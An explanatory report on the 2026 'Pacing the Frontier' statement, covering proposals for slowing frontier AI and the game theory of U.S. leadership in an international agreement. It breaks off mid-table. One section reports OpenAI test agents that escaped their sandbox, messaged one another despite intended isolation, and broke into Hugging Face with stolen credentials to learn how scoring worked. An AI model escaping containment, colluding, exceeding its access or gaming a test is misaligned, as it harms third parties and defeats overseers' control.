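# Whether a U.S. Government Endorsement Could Anchor an International Effort to Pace Frontier AI Development

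## What AI company employees asked of the U.S. government

*Pacing the Frontier* ("the July statement") is a short public statement published on 28 July 2026 by employees of leading artificial intelligence companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories, who numbered more than a thousand on the first day, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of AI development. Governments and companies could use these tools to slow the most advanced work together if they ever had to. Signing did not mean calling for a slowdown now, although some signatories do want one.

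### Frontier AI and automated research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and operate a web browser, unlike older systems that could only play chess or recognise faces. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a call by the American standards body ANSI for participants in new standards work, singles out nearly the same systems on the grounds that they may pose distinct risks to public safety, including new cyber and biological threats. A frontier model one year is ordinary the next, so any rule for "the frontier" needs a way to determine which models currently count.

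Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run these models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or, more roughly, in numbers of chips. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in data centres. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that the companies have found a way to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence".

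In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test their successors. Some of this already happens. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatories' comments made on launch day by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes one from Alex Cloud of Anthropic. He says that a year earlier he wrote his own code and used Claude for suggestions, but now he writes none and gives high-level instructions to Claude, which runs the experiments. This is not all of research, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

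If AI takes over that part too, or enough of it, each generation of AI could speed up the making of the next. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and adds that the company has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable. A looser kind of loop starts earlier. If a model halves the time its makers need for the next one, and the next one halves it again, progress accelerates even while people still make every important decision. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that he saw signs of faster progress in the coming years, contrary to a common expectation that it would hold steady or slow.

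Scientific American quoted two skeptics of the warning. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of boarding a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern and thought that things might or might not speed up. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was reporting a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The July statement's signatories write that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict and that the risk is real, so their warning does not depend on the strongest predictions.

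### The wording of the request

The statement consists of two paragraphs and a one-sentence request. The signatories warn that companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, build security measures and strengthen oversight, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

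That obstacle explains why the letter went to a government. If one company could slow down without too much harm to itself, its staff could have taken the matter to their own management. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each gains more by refusing, whatever the other does. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported experts' view that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that the labs want a government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, commented that antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, also hamper coordination. The U.S. government could help with these problems because it can impose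 one rule on every American company at once.

The same logic applies between countries, but the United States is itself a competitor, and no authority above it and its rivals can impose a common rule. This is presumably why the signatories asked for an international effort and not just a domestic law. The lack of such an authority also makes their request hard to fulfil.

The request leaves most of its terms undefined. The signatories want the government to "support" an effort, which could mean a friendly speech, a research budget, a seat at negotiations or a ratified treaty. They want the effort to be "international", but the text doesn't mention China, any other partner country or an existing forum. It also gives no examples of the "technical and governance tools" the effort should produce. A technical tool might be a way of detecting a large training run, and a governance tool might be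 a rule on who decides when to slow down, but these are guesses. The effort is meant to pace "the frontier of automated AI development", which sounds narrower than the "frontier-wide progress" in the preceding paragraph. This could mean limiting AI systems that do AI research or limiting frontier models altogether. The most concrete detail comes just before the request, where the signatories present the effort as building on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases".

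Nolan found the language careful and slightly vague, and guessed that the drafters had the regulatory climate in mind. For two months, the Trump administration had been restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on Capitol Hill that his company had also helped with the wording. The vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures across rival companies. It also means that the U.S. government could grant the request by doing very little, since a cabinet secretary speaking favorably of the effort at a summit would count as support.

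Some coverage overstated what the signatories had asked for. A CNN report, published by ABC7 Los Angeles as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), opened by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. The signed text contains no such demand. Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that "It is not a call to stop". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, backed by a third party.

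### The signatories and their disagreements

The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and 1,386 by September. The copy that akrolsmir made on launch day has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Nearly half of those signatories (533) worked at Anthropic, with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 others. All four of the named companies are American.

Much of the list's weight came from its senior signatories. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Clark and Jared Kaplan. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Sekhon signed from Google DeepMind, and the company's co-founder Shane Legg had also signed by September. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, was also near the top of the September list.

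Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, so the request came largely from the industry itself rather than from staff opposing management. Sceptics had already suggested to Scientific American that Anthropic's June warning could be a business strategy to draw regulators toward the frontier while the company kept racing for it. The argument about competition does not depend on the motives of the people making it, but the suspicion gives a government reason to ask who would gain from any particular tool.

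The signatories' comments are personal and differ on most of what the request leaves open. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. David Clyde, also of OpenAI, fears every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case it becomes so. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought it might never be necessary, but signed because she believed a crisis would be a bad time to invent a way to do it.

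Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Other signatories described ways this could happen. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, objected that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that if rules cover only public models, the strongest capabilities might move into private systems that outsiders cannot examine. Song warned against arbitrary thresholds that stifle innovation and miss the real risk. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, worried about America slowing down while its competitors carry on.

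The signers also differ on who should move first. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG [U.S. government] gets involved." Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now and considers voluntary commitments insufficient. Schulman also hoped that the statement would help create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Jeff Klingner of Google applied the same idea internationally, arguing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the United States and at the various labs all see that the others also want to slow down. Alex Zhao of OpenAI was more pessimistic. In his view, an arrangement among American labs might be straightforward, but an arms race with China could drive everyone to take terrible risks. Few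 of these engineers and scientists claim any expertise in diplomacy, and their comments mainly show that people who signed the same sentence had quite different agreements in mind. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, made a similar point when she asked for far more clarity on what the ability to pace would mean.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their usual refusals to do such work and placed them in an environment without direct internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the environment to the outside,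 reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's servers, partly with stolen credentials. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they broke in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

OpenAI first said that the agents had gone after the solutions to the test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, later examined the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

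The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not build a better model, so this was not recursive self-improvement. The incident is relevant to the July statement because the statement mentions systems that people cannot understand or control. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that worries about self-improvement and control are connected, because it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to systems whose goals are not clearly the ones their makers intended. The incident also exposes a weakness in the statement's starting point, since a government that monitors only releases would not have seen the problem. It began in an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

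Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, cited AI break-ins when he backed the July statement on 4 August (*STATEMENT*, 2026). A month later, state lawmakers called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In a September essay, Amodei went beyond the July statement and argued outright for slower progress. Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the essay took the attack as its motivating incident, but he doubted that the measures Amodei proposed would meet the risk.

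### Whether support could work

Whether anyone should slow AI is a separate question from whether U.S. government support could bring about an international arrangement to slow it. Someone may think a slowdown urgent and still expect American backing to change nothing in Beijing, or may think pacing a mistake and oppose U.S. support precisely because it might succeed. Moore's answer to the first question depends on his answer to the second. He favours building the tools, but only an enforceable international arrangement would satisfy him, because he thinks the United States would lose ground without one.

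The July statement gives a reason why nobody will slow down alone, but no reason to expect that other governments would join an effort because Washington supported it, or that they would stay. For that, the United States would have to act as an anchor, meaning a state whose support makes others likely to join and stay when they otherwise would be unlikely to do either. The companies that employ most of the signatories are American, so Washington has direct authority over much of what an agreement would have to restrain. But the United States is also the strongest competitor in the race, and a rival may read its proposal to slow down as an attempt to stay ahead. The question is whether any support the U.S. government might realistically give could bring other states into an agreement on pacing and keep them in it.

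## What pacing frontier AI would involve

Pacing means deliberately moderating when anyone develops AI systems above a stated capability level, without necessarily stopping development. The definition comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the July statement, uses the term to mean moderating when such systems appear "within a given jurisdiction", which could be the United States alone or a group of countries. A government that wanted to support pacing would still have to choose the capability level, the territory and the timetable.

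A halt is a ban on developing AI above a stated level until certain conditions are met. A pacing scheme can begin with a temporary halt, as the simplest option offered by Lifland and colleagues does. Amodei distinguishes more sharply between pacing and halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of pacing can therefore disagree about whether to begin with a halt.

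Testing before release differs from pacing because it affects when the public gets a model, not how fast companies develop new ones. A company can use the unreleased model to build its successor during testing, so even a long test may not slow frontier development at all. Export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or other technology abroad, differ from pacing because they slow a rival without its consent and leave the country that imposes them free to go as fast as it likes. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

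### What a limit on compute leaves out

Inspectors could check a limit on compute by counting chips, but the limit would not account for better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the same hardware. Researchers combine compute and algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute, which is the computing power developers would have needed to get the same result with older algorithms.

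Suppose, for illustration, that compute triples every year and that better algorithms also triple what each operation achieves. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows ninefold a year. If an agreement froze compute and nothing else changed, effective compute would still triple each year. After two years, developers would have 9 times the effective compute they started with, instead of 81 times, and they would take four years to reach 81 times. In this example, a compute cap halves the speed of progress.

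The equal split is a simplification, though Davidson made a similar guess in 2023 in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, attributing about half of the previous five years' progress to software. Treating the two factors as independent is a bigger simplification, because people who work on algorithms need chips for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) therefore model spending on compute as an input to algorithmic progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. If freezing compute also cut the algorithmic gain from threefold to twofold a year, the cap would slow progress considerably more than the simple calculation suggests.

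It is uncertain how much caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute each innovation had taken to develop. He considered caps as tight as eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the total compute that went into GPT-2, a 2019 model, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also found that the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year, so a cap might slow progress more in later years.

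Automated research could have the opposite effect. Davidson thought that AI able to do all of AI research might speed up software progress by, say, a factor of ten, unless diminishing returns or other bottlenecks prevented it. At that rate, the threefold gain that took a year in the illustration would take about five weeks, with no new chips. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes runaway progress driven by software alone, so it cannot show how likely that is. If the July statement is right about automation, a pacing scheme has to restrain research as well as hardware.

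### Amodei's plan and the speed limit

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing access to a frontier company similar to that of its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where there are legal obstacles. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". An international effort, the July statement's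 main request, is therefore the part of the plan that Amodei hedges most.

Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models how training goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

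The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns the plan into an outline for American legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth principle is pacing the frontier itself.

The speed limit would require a company that finishes a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports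 that Amodei said the 14 days could grow over time.

A fixed wait has little effect while generations of AI are far apart. For a company that takes a year to produce each generation, 14 days adds about 4%. If automated research cut the year to a month, the same 14 days would add almost 50%, and a 90-day wait would hold the company to about three generations a year instead of twelve. The speed limit is therefore fairly well aimed at a runaway loop, but it would do little to slow progress in general. It does not limit how much each generation can improve, and human researchers and older models can keep working during the wait.

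Congress would set the length of the wait, and each model's wait would end after that number of days. Under Amodei's broader idea of pacing, companies should take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. Foreign inspectors could probably agree on whether 90 days had passed, but they would find it much harder to agree on what counts as adequate time.

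### The AI Futures Project's domestic options

Lifland and colleagues wrote down their ideas in "the better part of a week" and call them tentative. They nonetheless think the U.S. government could already make American companies pace frontier development with little setup, and that preparation would mainly make pacing cheaper and more effective. They offer four options, from easiest to most demanding.

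The easiest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, or running finished models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until the government can replace it with rules that let training resume.

One replacement would divide each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the rule would instead require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. That would give them little reason to hide valuable work there. The government would measure the capabilities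 of frontier models and adjust the percentages accordingly.

Instead of dividing compute, the government could restrict which models companies use to automate their research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only those that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei's speed limit works the same way, but this wait is three times the maximum he proposes for the law and nearly twenty times what Anthropic has adopted. They want the delay partly to postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

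Lifland and colleagues consider a ceiling on risk the ideal option. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would enforce a limit, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. A company could advance quickly if it had a strong safety case but would otherwise have to slow down. The 1% is only an example, but a steady 1% a month amounts to about 11% over a year, which few people would consider cautious. Lifland and colleagues concede that such estimates are subjective and that this makes the scheme more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

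Under all four options, the government sets the limit and can loosen it, and auditors or assessors check compliance. The government could start any of them without a foreign partner, although Lifland and colleagues recommend moving to international pacing as early as possible.

### Plan A

A few weeks before the July statement, the same group, the AI Futures Project, had published a far more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Its scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Their agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

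*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which countries first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. They don't have to publish the model weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run a copy.

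Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability from the early 2030s and raise it together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and put AI systems of that level to work on alignment. They go beyond that level only when they are very certain that the systems share human aims, which the scenario places around 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the others check, with no global regulator, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

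The group calls a lasting halt Plan S and has some sympathy for it, but thinks even a well-run version could collapse within a decade or so, restarting the race under worse conditions. A long halt would also give secret projects time to catch up. The group writes that the choice between the plans depends on how stable one expects a deal between Washington and Beijing to be, and on whether building more capable AI early helps or harms safety. A long halt would look more reasonable if U.S. support could anchor an agreement for decades, but if the agreement could last only a few years, the parties would have to use the time quickly.

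### A halt by treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement for a halt. Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely, and people could go on using existing AI.

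The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for the frontier models of 2025. According to the draft, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which anyone could already download. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. With the illustrative threefold yearly gain, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would after two years achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start, which is more than either of those models used. To address this, the draft lets the parties change the thresholds and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Barnett, who doubted that compute caps would be enough,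 co-wrote the draft. By contrast, Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, on the expectation that they will then invest less in discovering new ones.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses another problem with the thresholds. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, and a count of training operations does not include this extra computation.

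An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others able to join later. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The two governments might well disagree about when that point had been reached. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also describe how to reach the agreement in stages, so a government could support early steps without endorsing the final ban.

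### The Institute for Progress on the July statement

Because these designs differ so much, a government could reasonably ask for a narrower starting point. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American innovation policy think tank, tried to provide one. It first examined three claims it found in the July statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace development is a good response.

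IFP found empirical support for the claim about automation, with some uncertainty. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP had less evidence that partial automation was already speeding up progress overall. Anthropic's own measurements showed a faster trend, but those of the research group Epoch AI showed no such change as of August, before Amodei reported a drastic acceleration in September.

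The risks were harder to measure, and IFP relied on qualitative arguments that it could not rule out. Faster progress might give attackers new abilities before defenders could prepare, or leave companies unable to monitor their own systems. It might also open a wide gap between companies' internal models and those available to everyone else.

On the third claim, IFP called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and said its value would depend on how governments carried it out. Under IFP's own conditional version, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Progress under such a rule might still be much faster than today. This is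 very different from MIRI's halt, although both could be called pacing. IFP's version also leaves the thresholds, which are the hardest part, to be set later.

For the near term, IFP wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and are worthwhile even if the risks prove small. The measures should not penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that could easily be misused. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and joint work with industry on ways to verify an agreement. It also recommends that the government use its talks with China to draft guidelines on rapid capability growth, while tightening export controls. Washington could do most of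 this without deciding whether to slow AI development, which makes it the easiest kind of support to give and perhaps the least likely to change what another country does.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, objects more to the source of these ideas than to their content. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes and that his proposals are potentially good. But he notes that they all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public, and he expects the company to revise them whenever they hinder it. He thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation.

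Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works at Anthropic for a fifth of what its employees earn will sooner or later apply for a job there. If Anthropic matches the salary, the evaluator depends on Anthropic for income. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

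Amodei had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, so the two men disagree less about compulsion than Karpf suggests. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Amodei went further in November and warned that the public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

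These replies address enforcement better than the question of who writes the rule, since a company that drafts the rule can still choose a number that suits it. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone is equally consistent with Karpf's suspicion that commercial interests come first and with the July statement's argument about competition. In either case, a government would have to set the number.

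A government can also choose designs that the companies did not write and would not like. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to strongly oppose Plan A, which would require them to publish their algorithms and let dozens of competitors catch up. A president who chose a similar plan would have a good answer to Karpf, but could no longer count on support from the executives who signed in July.

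## How one state's support could anchor an agreement

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both put the United States among the first members, but a member anchors an agreement only if its support affects whether other states join and stay.

Suppose China had a 10% chance of joining a pacing agreement if Washington stayed out and a 60% chance if Washington backed it. Washington's support would then anchor China's entry. If that support raised the chance only from 10% to 15%, Washington would have gone first with little effect on China's decision. If it raised the chance from 60% to 65%, China would probably have joined anyway. Anchoring China's entry would not guarantee that it stayed, since China might join because of an American promise and leave once that promise began to look doubtful.

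A state can also be necessary without being an anchor. An agreement that left out most of the frontier companies would restrain very little, so American participation may be indispensable, but a U.S. signature might not persuade China to sign. An anchor's support is not sufficient either, because the parties still need terms they can accept and some way to check compliance. An anchor doesn't have to sign first, since a government may bring another in by credibly promising to sign as soon as the other does.

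### Agreeing on the same slowdown

Governments that want to slow AI development together still have to agree on how to do it, and existing proposals range from a 14-day wait to a ban that could last decades. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) used the term focal point for an option that stands out enough for each party to expect the other to choose it. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

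An outsider can create a focal point where none exists. In another of Schelling's puzzles, someone who has lost $16 offers the finder a reward of $2, and the finder demands half. Each has to write down a claim without consulting the other, and if the claims are incompatible, both lose the money. A mediator suggests a reward of about $5. All 15 people who tried the puzzle, as either owner or finder, chose $5.

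A public American proposal might do the same for a capability threshold or a timetable for inspections. The United States is hardly a neutral mediator, but Schelling found that people often accept a focal point that favours the other side, because failing to coordinate would leave them worse off. A statement of support for some kind of international effort wouldn't help much, because it would leave states with many possible agreements to choose from. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who headed for the house all met, while the four who headed for a crossroads each picked a different one.

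A focal point also helps only people who would go to the meeting place if they expected to find the other person there. If each would rather stay at home while the other makes the trip, making the meeting place more obvious won't get either of them to go.

### Paying for what everyone can use

The economic historian Kindleberger had a different reason for thinking that the world economy needed a leader. *Hegemonic Stability Theory*, a review of the evidence for his idea, explains that he regarded economic stability as a public good, which every country enjoys whether or not it has helped to provide it. Small and medium-sized countries are therefore tempted to leave that work to others. Only a dominant country has enough power and enough to gain to provide stability on its own, so there has to be "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". In *The Demand for International Regimes*, the political scientist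 Keohane (1982) likewise noted that actors who are large relative to the whole group have more reason to provide collective goods themselves.

The tools that the July statement asks for look like a public good of this kind. If an American laboratory found a cheap way to detect large training runs, every government could use it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. In his main example, the two countries can sustain the pause for almost 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it for almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they never agree to pause. Gan invented the national payoffs behind these figures, so they are not a basis for planning, but they show how paying for research that makes monitoring cheaper could help hold an agreement together.

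One country would find it harder to slow development alone. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken. Doing so for a full year cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. But these figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once either finishes the risky stretch of development. If the follower still has to go through that stretch, even a two-year joint pause leaves the probability at 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption. In either case, a leader that wants to pause for longer than a year needs the follower's cooperation.

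Kindleberger's view suggests that an arrangement will fall apart when its leader weakens. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) disagreed. He argued that international regimes, the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge, are easier to maintain than to create, so governments may keep a regime going under conditions in which they could never have set it up. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) recalled that he had been answering people who expected the collapse of American hegemony to bring a new era of conflict.

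This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a few years of American support would be enough to get an inspectorate started. However, Keohane was writing about trade and money, and about a leading country that had grown relatively weaker but had not withdrawn. If a U.S. president withdrew from a pacing agreement, it would no longer cover many of the companies it was meant to restrain. The inspectors' methods and records would probably survive and make a later agreement easier, but it is hard to see why China would keep its own limits in the meantime.

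### The smallest group worth joining

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used *k* for the smallest number of participants who gain from cooperating even if everyone else stays out. Whalers who agree on a quota gain nothing from it, however many they are, if enough others keep hunting without limit. A lighthouse is different because shipowners who use the light without paying do no harm, so those who pay need only enough partners to make each share affordable.

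One state can usefully support verification research on its own, just as it could build a lighthouse. Pacing is more like a whaling quota, which works only if enough of the major whalers observe it. Twenty countries without frontier companies could sign a pacing agreement and gain almost nothing while the United States and China kept racing. Schelling's basic model treats all participants as identical, but he notes that one with twice the influence and twice the exposure can count as two. The United States and China would count as a great many. The smallest group worth joining probably has to include both. If so, the United States could not start with its allies and expect their restraint to benefit them before China joined.

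An anchor has to change what others want to do, which is harder than making a small group worthwhile. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, studied groups that can do this. They started from a bad equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and looked for the smallest coalition that could tip everyone into a good one. An anchoring state would be a one-member coalition of this kind.

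No third party can enforce an agreement between sovereign states, so the members must want to keep it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled this problem and found that usually only small coalitions form, especially when cooperation would bring large gains, because a country that stays out benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Pacing may need only a few members, which would help. But its supporters believe the gains would be enormous, and in Barrett's models that makes a large coalition harder to sustain.

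### Making support believable

A government that intends to race has a strong reason to praise pacing, since it would benefit most if its rival slowed down, so Beijing would learn little from an American speech supporting it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which leaders can make their intentions more credible. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties that people at home will impose on them if they don't follow through. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops.

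CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. A government might tie its hands by voting for a resolution in an international body or by publicly committing itself to testing AI models. It might sink costs by building expensive test facilities or requiring licences for AI algorithms. CSET also lists installment costs, which the government keeps incurring over time. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats institutions both as a means of creating commitments and as costly signals, so joining one can serve either purpose.

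Reassuring a rival is generally harder than convincing it that a threat is serious. A government that means to fight loses little by mobilising troops to show it, since it may need them anyway, but one that slows AI development to prove its good intentions gives up part of its lead even if it is sincere. Washington would therefore have to give up enough to persuade Beijing, but not so much that no American government would do it.

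### A game with two states

A small game shows how belief and verification work together. Two states each choose to pace or race. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| State A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

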